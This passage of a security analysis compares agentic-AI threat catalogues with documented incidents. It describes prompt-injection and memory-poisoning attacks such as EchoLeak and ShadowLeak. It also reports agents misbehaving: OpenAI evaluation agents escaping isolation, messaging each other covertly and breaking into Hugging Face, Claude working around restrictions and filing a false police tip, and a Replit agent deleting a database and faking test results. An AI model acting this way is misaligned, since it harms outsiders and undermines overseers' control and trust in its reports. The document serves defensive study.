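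| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor did best, but it needs a large second model to read everything and still missed about a third of the attacks. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. It caught 84.4% of the attacks that left clear signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. In one of the latter, a document stated that employees normally re-enter their Wi-Fi password at an address that belonged to the attacker.

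That document contains no instruction, so even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly could store the false statement and repeat it to an employee. The memory needs a check on where claims come from, separate from any defence against prompt injection.

In Gao and colleagues' results across all three levels, the general detector reduced successful attacks from 62.6% to 27.7%, while the combined memory defences reduced them to 10.7%. The component defence was clearly better against attacks that pass through memory, but it would not stop an email from making the agent leak data within the same session.

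Training the model to resist planted instructions also works across components, because the same model reads the mail, the tool descriptions and the memory. The gap between 0.4% and 49.7% suggests how much this training could achieve, although both figures come from tool poisoning alone. Rules on where data may flow are another possibility, but Doshi and colleagues had checked theirs only in a simplified model of a calendar agent.

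### EchoLeak from entry to data loss

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711, is a useful test because it passed through several components. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks it into four ingredients:

1. An outsider could put text in front of Copilot by sending an email.
2. Copilot could read the organisation's private content.
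3. Copilot followed instructions in the text that it retrieved.
4. Something in the product could send a request to an outside address.

In the researchers' demonstration, the email made Copilot collect data from outside the email and encode it in a request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer.

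Defenders already had a warning from an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and described in *Trust No AI* (2024). A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Amazon fixed a similar problem in Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

The pattern later recurred in ShadowLeak, where a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature look for sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from ChatGPT's service, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

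Here is how EchoLeak fits the six schemes, going by their definitions:

| Scheme | Label | What the label would have told a defender |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threat catalogue | T6 goal manipulation, T2 tool misuse | Watch for changes of goal, check tool calls, and look for sequences that bypass a policy |
| OWASP's Top 10 | ASI01 goal hijack, ASI02 tool misuse | Give the assistant less freedom to act after it reads outside mail |
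| MAESTRO | Layers 2, 1 and 7, and cross-layer data leakage | Follow outside text from the document search through the model to whatever leaves the system |
| ATLAS | Prompt infiltration, collection, exfiltration | Detect or block any one of these steps |
| The six agencies' families | Design and configuration, privilege | Reduce what the assistant can read |
| MIT's risk repository | Privacy and security (leaked information, attacks) | Work out whose data could get out and how much it would matter |

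Of these, only OWASP's catalogue, MAESTRO and the MIT repository would have been much use when the flaw became public in June 2025. The Top 10, ATLAS's techniques for agents and the six agencies' guidance came later.

All six labels lead to sensible advice, but none identifies the software that displays Copilot's answers, which turned its output into an outgoing request. A team listing Copilot's tools would include mail, file search and the calendar, but might easily leave out the display software because people don't usually think of it as a tool.

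For this part of the system, OWASP does recommend limiting the agent's ability to print links. But the recommendation is in the entry on human manipulation (T15), which concerns a person trusting a bad link, and EchoLeak did not need to persuade anyone. A defender who looked up goal manipulation or tool misuse would have had no reason to read T15, although its advice comes closest to what Amazon did.

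The attack-step and layered schemes do better here because they make the analyst trace the data to the point where it leaves the system. The agencies' advice would not have closed off that point, but it would have reduced the loss. The harm label helps the analyst decide which mailboxes and folders are too sensitive to connect to Copilot, a decision the others leave out.

### Why permitted steps can add up to a violation

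Copilot was allowed to read the email, search the company's files and produce output containing an address. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, explain how such steps can be harmless one at a time and still break a rule together. In their model, security is a relation between an action and its context. The context includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, who has logged in, and a set *R* of permitted pairs, which records who may access what and where information may go. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

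- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is allowed, and the steps so far serve it.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the objective.
- **Source authorisation:** every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the objective anyway.
- **Data isolation:** for every source *s* of the data and every destination *s′*, the pair (*s*, *s′*) is in *R*.

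The exception under source authorisation exists because users often want an agent to follow outside text. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F serves the request even though it comes from a stranger, while an instruction on the same page to email the user's data does not. In this model, indirect prompt injection is an action that was caused by an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's objective.

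An agent is a confused deputy when it acts for a user on its own permission instead of the user's. For example, the pair (agent, salary file) is in *R*, but (user, salary file) is not, and the agent uses its own permission to access the file for the user.

Data isolation explains EchoLeak best. Company files may go to Copilot, and Copilot may send requests to the web, so both pairs are in *R*, but the pair (company files, attacker's server) is not. Data can therefore pass through two permitted steps and reach a place it is not permitted to go. Software that checks each step separately will approve both, while software that tracks the data's origin will block the second. Analysts using STPA reach a similar result by asking in which circumstances a command becomes unsafe.

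Siu and colleagues say that all four conditions in their formal definition are necessary, but the third, source authorisation, is redundant. The second condition already requires the action to serve the objective, and any action that does so automatically meets the third. In their own example, a recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation even though paying serves the request, but under their definition it would be one only if it failed the data isolation condition. A stricter third condition would have to distinguish instructions a user has delegated to a web page from choices that only the user should make.

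The conditions are also ideals, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can only approximate the functions needed to check them. Checking data isolation, for example, requires a function that traces every piece of text to its source, but a language model blends its sources when it writes a summary. A company can approximate this function cautiously by treating everything the model writes after reading a private file as private.

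In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate an attack that splits a harmful program into steps that each look harmless and has the OpenClaw agent assemble them. The assembled program used up the machine's resources and disrupted its service, but stole nothing. A check on any single command would probably have approved it. Deng and colleagues conclude that defences at single points are inadequate against multi-stage attacks. They still arrange their own recommendations by stage, from vetting plugins at the start to restricting commands at the end, because each control has to be applied at some stage.

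For data leaks, security practitioners have a simpler rule of thumb. An agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions would have stopped EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the office assistant's salary leak. A team can apply the rule in a few minutes without a formal model or a catalogue.

However, each removal limits what the office assistant can do. It cannot find the mail thread about Lisbon without private data, or read messages from customers without untrusted content. Removing the outward channel, as least agency would suggest, probably limits it less than either of the other removals.

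The rule covers only leaks. A patient who gets the wrong prescription because of MINJA suffers harm without any data leaving the hospital. Likewise, the assistant only has to display the wrong bank details for the employee to pay a fraudulent supplier.

### Where the component is a reliable guide

When an attack arrives as text, knowing which component was attacked is a more reliable guide to where to limit the damage than to where the damage begins. Malicious text can come in through an email, a web page, a tool's result or another agent's message. Gao and colleagues found that poisoned content did more harm when it reached the memory through tools or other agents than through the user, so the people who run the memory often can't control how it gets in. They can still refuse to store claims that have no known source.

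The same holds for tools. The owner of the mail tool cannot predict which sentence the model will obey, but the owner of the payment tool only has to check whether an account is new and whether a person has confirmed it by some other route. Ordinary software can enforce these checks without interpreting any text, wherever the false bank details came from.

Some threats begin in the component that their entry names. An attacker who steals an access token starts with the agent's identity, so short-lived tokens counter the threat where it begins. A malicious tool description enters when someone connects the tool, so a review at that moment can keep it out. For these threats, an engineer can put the defence in the component that the catalogue names. For T2 or T6, whoever receives the entry should first list everything the model might read before it acts, including material that belongs to other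 teams.

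## Harm without an attacker and harm to outsiders

Listing everything a model reads is useful only when the harm starts with something it has read. An agent can also do damage because it misunderstood its task, or because it took a forbidden shortcut that was the easiest way to finish. The people harmed may work for another organisation and may never have heard of the agent. Security bodies wrote their catalogues mainly to help organisations defend themselves against attackers, so harm without an attacker and harm to outsiders don't fit easily into them.

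### Two definitions of misaligned behaviour

OWASP's main entry for damage without an attacker is misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), but its two definitions of the threat differ on whether an attacker is involved. In the reference table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the longer description, which a designer reaches by answering the six questions, it occurs when attackers exploit either prompt injection or a model's tendency to get around constraints.

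The five scenarios under the longer description fit the table better because none mentions an attacker. In one, an agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody can shut it down. In another, an agent obtains confidential information about company mergers and trades on it illegally.

The difference affects which controls a reader finds. The table recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks and having a person confirm risky actions. Playbook 1, which is supposed to cover T7, includes neither. Its stated goal is to stop attackers from manipulating the agent's intent, and its reactive measures are mostly meant to detect changes of goal. They could catch a hijacked agent, but the agent that traded on the merger information may have pursued profit throughout. The playbook also recommends monitoring whether the agent keeps to its defined role, which would be more likely to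 catch that agent.

Few other entries cover harm without an attacker. Poor logging (T8) needs no attacker, and a cascading hallucination (T5) can start with the model's own mistake, although all four of OWASP's scenarios for T5 involve an attacker. Tool misuse (T2) requires an attacker, so it doesn't cover an agent that misuses a tool on its own, even though the entry's name describes that case best.

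### The Replit database under supply chain attacks

The catalogue includes a real case of unprompted damage, but lists it under supply chain compromise (T17). A coding agent made by the software company Replit hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP gives three causes: too little separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and prompts that ran without validation.

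OWASP's description of T17 begins with adversaries who compromise a component upstream, such as a plugin or a prompt. The Replit case has no adversary, and OWASP names no compromised component. There is still an argument for the placement, since a business that builds software with Replit's agent depends on a supplier's product, and the T17 table entry extends to components that are "otherwise harmful". But each placement leads the reader to different controls:

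| Placement | Control that OWASP recommends | Likely effect in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| T17 Supply chain | Sign components digitally | None, because the agent was genuine |
| T17 Supply chain | Run agents in isolated environments | Keeps the deletion away from the production database |
| T7 Misaligned behaviour | Have a person confirm high-risk actions | Gives someone the chance to refuse the deletion |
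| T7 Misaligned behaviour | Test whether the agent's statements are true | Could expose the false test results |
| T5 Cascading hallucination | Check the model's output before a critical decision | Could reveal that the fake database did not exist |

A team that read only T17 would find the sandbox, probably the most important control here, but would have no reason to ask how it could learn of a failure that the agent's own reports conceal.

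### The behaviour family in the agencies' guidance

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give more space to harm that occurs without an attacker. Three of their four types of behaviour risk can arise without one: misaligned goals, deception, and capabilities that the designers did not anticipate. The fourth is malicious exploitation.

The agencies' example of a misaligned goal is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The placement implies that the company should rewrite the goal or add limits to it, since nothing is wrong with the agent's memory, tools or credentials. However, safe goals are hard to write. Earlier in the same guidance, the agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a measurable goal, without any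 limit that would protect the updates.

The agencies warn that a deceptive agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it. An agent may also behave differently during evaluation. A company therefore can't rely entirely on tests before deployment or the agent's own account of its work. It also needs evidence from systems the agent does not control.

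The family's introductory scenario, in which a patching agent deletes firewall logs, is a less helpful example of harm without an attacker because a malicious insider makes the request. Checking the requester's authority would not stop the agent that disables updates, because the administrator who set its goal was authorized to do so.

### OpenAI's evaluation agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left messages for each other in an internal service that stores software packages, found a way to reach the internet through it, and looked for answers to their test tasks on other companies' systems.

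The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They had also taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. No person directed them to do any of this. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went ahead.

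When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The event was an attack by an outsider for Hugging Face but misbehaviour by its own software for OpenAI, so whether it had an attacker depends on which company classifies it.

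OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. This suggests that many agents were stuck and that the test gave them no acceptable way to stop.

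Several component entries describe parts of the incident. Misaligned behaviour (T7) covers the cheating, as does the Top 10's entry on rogue agents (ASI10). The agents also used other people's credentials (T9), gained administrator rights (T3), and acted on goals in each other's messages (T12). In early July, their activity had overloaded the package service and taken it down (T4). But OWASP defines T3, T4, T9 and T12 as things attackers do, so a team applying the definitions strictly would be left with T7.

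In MIT's risk repository, the incident belongs under privacy and security, and under three parts of the domain on AI system failures: conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks. The repository also classifies risks by intent. The incident could count as intentional, because the agents set out to break in, or as unintentional, because OpenAI did not want them to.

Neither kind of list has a category for the impossible tasks, which were part of the test rather than of any agent, or for a communication failure inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the package service's outage in July did not know how significant the messages were. They had the service rebuilt and resumed the tests, and within days the agents found new ways to communicate and get online.

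### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes smaller incidents. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often such incidents happen.

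The clearest case is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police page about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, the model used the page's form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the website did not describe a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

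The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

The four kinds of action in Anthropic's report fit the existing headings to different degrees:

| What Claude did | Closest component entries | Type of harm | What neither captures |
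|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server through a software flaw | T7, T11 (code execution) | Security breach | T11 is about protecting the operator's own systems, but this server belonged to someone else |
| Reached data without the required token or fee | T7, T3 (privilege) | Unauthorised access, and possibly lost income | MIT's nearest heading for the unpaid fee is fraud, which it lists under malicious actors |
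| Sent the false tip | T7 | False information | The test used a live site that investigators rely on for information from witnesses |
| Used link shorteners to get around limits in its web tool | T7, T2 (tool misuse) | No obvious loss | Unpaid use of a service whose owner had no part in the test |

T7 fits every row, so it is little help in deciding what to fix. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That suggests changes to training, which Anthropic says it is making. The false tip looks like a different problem, because the instructions allowed the form and there was no restriction to work around. The model could have told the truth without breaking its rules.

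A register sorted by harm can record incidents like these more simply, but it may also simplify the cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that lists Anthropic's earlier and more serious incidents, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, so the remedy would be to configure the tests properly.

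Anthropic's own assessment shows why that may not be enough. The company edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Both the model and the test environment needed attention, although Anthropic also notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop.

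### The agent as an untrusted insider

Security specialists have a strong reply to the complaint that they neglect such cases in their catalogues. Many of the controls they recommend work whatever the agent's reason for acting. An agent with no access to the production database cannot delete it, whether it is following a planted instruction, hallucinating or pursuing a badly chosen goal. Isolation keeps a mistake made in testing from affecting live systems, and good logs help people find and undo the damage. A company often can't tell at first whether someone has hijacked its agent, and these controls let the company act before it finds out.

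The reply can go further and treat the agent as an untrusted insider. Companies already plan for employees who have legitimate access and may steal, commit sabotage or make mistakes. They limit what each person can reach, require a second person's approval for dangerous actions and keep records that the employee can't alter. A company can do all this without knowing what an employee is thinking, and by the same reasoning it doesn't need to know why a model produced a command.

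The agencies already use part of this model when they warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, using its legitimate access to take data or disable defences while it appears to work normally. Research suggests extending the comparison to agents that nobody has compromised. In case studies by Anthropic, models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, as a dishonest employee might.

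The incidents offer some support for this approach. Two of the three causes OWASP gives for the Replit deletion are failures of isolation. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. However, both companies judged their safeguards against incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new kind of misbehaviour.

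OpenAI plans to improve isolation and monitoring and to change how it trains and audits its models, so it evidently does not think containment is sufficient. An agent that keeps looking for a way out will eventually test any weakness in its sandbox, so making it less inclined to look also makes the sandbox more reliable.

The comparison with an employee also has limits. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many people but may not deter a model. Approval by a second agent is weaker than approval by a second employee. OWASP recommends that two agents or a person validate high-risk changes to authentication, but OpenAI's agents cooperated across tasks that were supposed to be separate. A second copy of the same model might approve what the first one proposed, so a person is a safer approver for serious actions.

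Records need similar protection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company should therefore keep its monitoring, and the credentials for it, out of the agents' reach.

Even intact records help only if someone reads them in time and understands them. OpenAI had signs of the message board in May. Anthropic found most of its October cases in a review of transcripts that began in July and concentrated first on cybersecurity tests. T8 covers actions that nobody can trace, but people at both companies could trace the actions once they looked. Both companies lacked prompt review and someone responsible for acting on the results.

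### Harm within granted permissions

Least privilege would probably not have stopped the false tip, because the agent only had to fill in a web form, which an agent that performs tasks on web pages would normally need to do. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the tip, and Anthropic has now done that for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. A company whose customers use an agent to book appointments online cannot do this.

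The office assistant could cause similar trouble. Suppose an employee asks it to postpone a meeting with a client, and it falsely tells the client that a colleague is seriously ill. The assistant has permission to move the meeting and write to the client. A rule against sending out private data might not block the message, because the illness is invented and doesn't come from a private file. The log would record the message, but the client would already have read it.

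Narrower permissions, in line with least privilege, would probably work in both cases. The company could let the assistant send a new time but no explanation, and Anthropic could have barred submissions to public authorities. But someone has to think of the harm before writing either rule, and the entry on tool misuse gives little help with this. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was sensible and fairly long, yet it left out false statements on a form. An analyst using STPA or a list of harms might ask what each permitted action could do to the person who receives it, and that would have had a better chance of exposing the gap.

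Whether an action is harmful can also depend on timing and circumstances. An agent that manages updates needs permission to postpone them, for instance during a hospital's busiest hours, but the same permission lets it postpone them indefinitely to preserve uptime. The company can set a maximum delay, but only after deciding how long it is willing to leave a known flaw unrepaired. Removing the permission would prevent indefinite delays but also legitimate ones.

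### Losses that fall on outsiders

A component catalogue starts from an organisation's system, so the losses it describes tend to be the organisation's own. The six agencies' introduction mentions lost productivity, disrupted services, privacy breaches and cyber security incidents. OWASP's description of T7 includes reputational damage, which covers harm to outsiders only to the extent that it hurts the company running the agent.

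OWASP's scenarios include outsiders as illustrations, such as patients at risk from dangerous medical advice and a person hired to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep programs out) by an agent that pretended to have a vision impairment. But none of the six questions requires the designer to identify who outside the organisation could be affected, so a team can complete the exercise without considering them.

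Most of the harm to outsiders in the Hugging Face incident fell on parties other than OpenAI's customers. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data, but a risk assessment limited to those would have missed the company whose servers the agents had entered.

Anthropic and the Philadelphia police assessed the false tip differently. Anthropic judged its impact by what happened, which was very little because the tip went to spam. The police were concerned about what false information could do to investigations and grieving families, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two judgements are compatible, because Anthropic's is about the outcome and the police's is about the risk and the right to be told. Neither OWASP's threat entries nor MIT's harm domains have a heading for failing to notify a harmed outsider promptly, although the delay can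 make the harm worse.

Outsiders also can't apply most of the recommended controls. Hugging Face could not reduce the privileges of OpenAI's agents, and the police could not put Claude in a sandbox. Both could only strengthen their own systems, as they would against any intruder or spammer. The operator has the most effective controls but may bear only a small part of the loss, so it has less reason to pay for them than the outsider would.

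The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks has the same weakness if an operator considers only the risks to itself. Trying out example tasks on random web pages could have looked like a low-risk test because it put none of Anthropic's data or money at obvious risk, but the owner of a page that collects evidence about murders would not see it that way.

The controls also protect outsiders when an operator applies them. An effective sandbox would have kept OpenAI's agents out of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An operator can identify which outsiders are exposed by checking who could receive the result of each action its agent is allowed to take. For the office assistant, these would include the clients it writes to and the airline whose seats the travel agent reserves. The company could require approval wherever a false message or booking would seriously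 harm them.

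## How much the catalogues cover and how consistently people apply them

The Replit deletion and the false police tip fit OWASP's entries poorly, but a few such cases can't show how common poor fits are. In 2026, several research groups compared whole catalogues with long lists of threats or hundreds of incidents.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored sixteen security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to systems with several agents. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest overall, at 65.3%, and also in the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest in development and operation. Across the sixteen frameworks, coverage was weakest for non-determinism and data leakage, and five threats were not covered by any of them.

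Most of the threat list came from a language model. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and had the model look for threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. An Nvidia-certified specialist in agents reviewed them, and the final list has 193 main threats in nine categories. Each framework then received a score for each threat on a three-point scale.

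The 65.3% probably overstates OWASP's coverage. The average score for non-determinism was 1.231 and the study's minimum expected average is 2, so the scale appears to run from 1 to 3. If the percentage is a share of the maximum score, OWASP averaged 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33.3%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's result would be about 48%, which fits better with the study's statement that no framework covers a majority of any category.

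The result also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. The list has separate entries for reviewers who approve too many requests, attackers who hijack keyboard shortcuts in an approval window, and approvals that go through when nobody answers in time. OWASP has one entry for overwhelmed reviewers (T10), and a scorer has to decide whether it covers all three. Two other entries on the list describe tools that run unseen behind inline suggestions, so a framework that omits this problem loses points twice. The study is a reasonable guide to which frameworks discuss multi-agent security in detail, but it can't show how much of the real danger OWASP covers.

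### Which threats researchers have tested

A threat can appear in a catalogue before anyone has tested it on a working agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and sorts the threats into 32 families. It labels each family by the part of the system affected, the boundary where the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kind of agent system on which researchers have tested it. For example, poisoning a shared memory affects memory, crosses the boundary between agents and violates the integrity of stored knowledge. These labels let an analyst record both where an attack enters and where it does damage, which avoids one of OWASP's difficulties.

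Baek and colleagues then examined 11 benchmarks and 22 studies that carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Human oversight, governance and attacks that last across sessions get less attention. Chu found the same for slow attacks. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups.

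Even the popular threats lack comparable tests. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, checks whether the attacker achieved their goal in a simulated environment. One test of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack checks whether agents changed their answers to exam questions, and the MAMA study measures how much personal data an attacker recovers. Agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable to Agent-in-the-Middle but leaked relatively little data in MAMA, so a designer can't call a chain safe or unsafe without specifying the attack. The gaps may be smaller across the whole field than Baek and colleagues found, because they left out attack studies that had released no materials.

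### What real incidents look like

OWASP keeps a public tracker that maps agent exploits and incidents to its threats. In May 2026, the GitHub user ppcvote (2026) proposed three additions because the tracker had no cases of agents that make cryptocurrency transactions. One was Freysa, a 2024 game in which players tried to make an agent break its only rule, never to approve an outgoing transfer. The proposal files it under goal hijack (ASI01) and human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). ASI09 looks like the wrong label because it concerns people who trust an agent too much, and the players were deceiving the agent.

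*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records and matches 451 of them to at least one entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents. The other 36 fell outside the list's scope, mostly because they were perception or planning failures in machines without generative AI.

Every record within the list's scope matched a category, partly because the matching rules are broad. Tool misuse (ASI02) covers any unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's permissions, and rogue agents (ASI10) covers harmful behaviour outside the agent's intended function, so few agent failures would fall outside both. Kumar and colleagues accept that complete coverage does not validate the categories.

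They also recorded how each event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw or threat that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up more than half of the records but account for only 5 of the 184 cases of real harm. EchoLeak, for example, counts as a demonstrated exploit because nobody documented harm to a customer. A tracker that mixes disclosures and demonstrations with cases of real harm mostly shows what security researchers have been working on.

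*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 199 incidents by root cause and found an even sharper contrast. The last column here matches those causes to OWASP's Top 10 by comparing definitions.

| Root cause | All incidents | Real-world harm | Closest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions planted in content | 82 | 2 | ASI01 |
| The agent takes a drastic action that people would normally confirm or limit | 27 | 21 | ASI02, ASI03 |
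| The agent goes beyond its assigned scope | 27 | 10 | ASI10 |
| The agent acts on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | ASI02 |
| The agent breaks an explicit rule | 8 | 7 | ASI10 |
| Other causes, mainly malicious components | 30 | 9 | ASI04 and others |
| Total | 199 | 72 | |

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the most common cause was an agent acting on the wrong thing. Such mistakes fit tool misuse in the OWASP Top 10, but OWASP's older catalogue requires an attacker for tool misuse (T2). Of the 89 attacks researchers demonstrated, 76 were prompt injection.

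The two collections differ in how much of the harm happened without an attacker. Among Kumar and colleagues' records of generative systems in which the agent acted, 34 of the 81 cases of real harm (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' collection. Their inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues leave out incidents caused by a malicious owner and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately, while Kumar and colleagues include criminals who run their own agents. Even 42% is a large share for a kind of harm that most of OWASP's catalogue does not cover.

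Most tests don't cover it either. Kumar and colleagues point out that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, another benchmark, involve planted instructions, so an agent could pass every one and still delete the wrong database.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reported causes produced the harm. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and, for nearly all of them, built a second version that lacked only the reported cause. Agents using five current models caused the harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. In the Replit reconstruction, where the coding agent's tests shared a database with the live site, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, agents left the records intact in all 15 sessions. These experiments support a diagnosis much better than a news report alone.

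News reports of incidents need to be checked against more detailed sources. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with such sources and had to correct 76. Two others conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a September study that consulted 23 experts, found no security reporting standard for AI agents. Without one, reports often omit what an analyst needs. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not show how the controls performed.

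### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP used incident data in a ranking for the first time in its 2026 Top 10 for language model applications, published on 4 August. Two of the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), explain the calculation in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which they describe as exploratory and unofficial.

About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance, although OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the full list. Language models also sorted 6,639 incidents from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and a statistical model corrected the counts for sorting errors. The practitioners' scores make up three-quarters of the final score, and the incident data makes up one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to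 override practitioners' judgement.

Prompt injection came first in the vote but only twelfth in the incidents. Misinformation came thirteenth in the vote and second in the incidents. OWASP combined scores, but ranks show the effect of the weights more simply:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Misinformation: 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25

Prompt injection therefore stays well ahead of other risks. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the limited incidents, which is that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but incident data can't confirm it, since a failed attack usually leaves no public record. Some cases may also be filed under their result, such as leaked data. Or criminals may not have used the technique much yet, which would also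 fit the two cases that Wang and colleagues found among 72.

Two newer threats show a similar gap. Practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth and attacks through MCP tools seventh among the 20 candidates, but both ranked sixteenth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson think the public record lags behind these threats. OWASP did not give either its own entry in the final ten.

Excessive agency, or giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects a shift from simple chat programs to agents that act. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes excessive agency as the risk, among those that moved up the list, on which the vote and the incidents agreed most clearly.

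The exact position is less certain than the rise. Lambros and Wilson found that the ranges for excessive agency, supply chain compromise and data poisoning overlap, so the data do not separate third place from fifth. They also decline to rank the last four entries, although the published list does. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth based on the vote alone, because the incident data gave no usable estimate for it.

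Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disputes OWASP's high ranking of excessive agency. According to ReversingLabs, he argues that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. The incidents Wang and colleagues collected give some reason to prefer OWASP's view, since many involved drastic actions that nobody had to approve.

### Whether two people would choose the same entry

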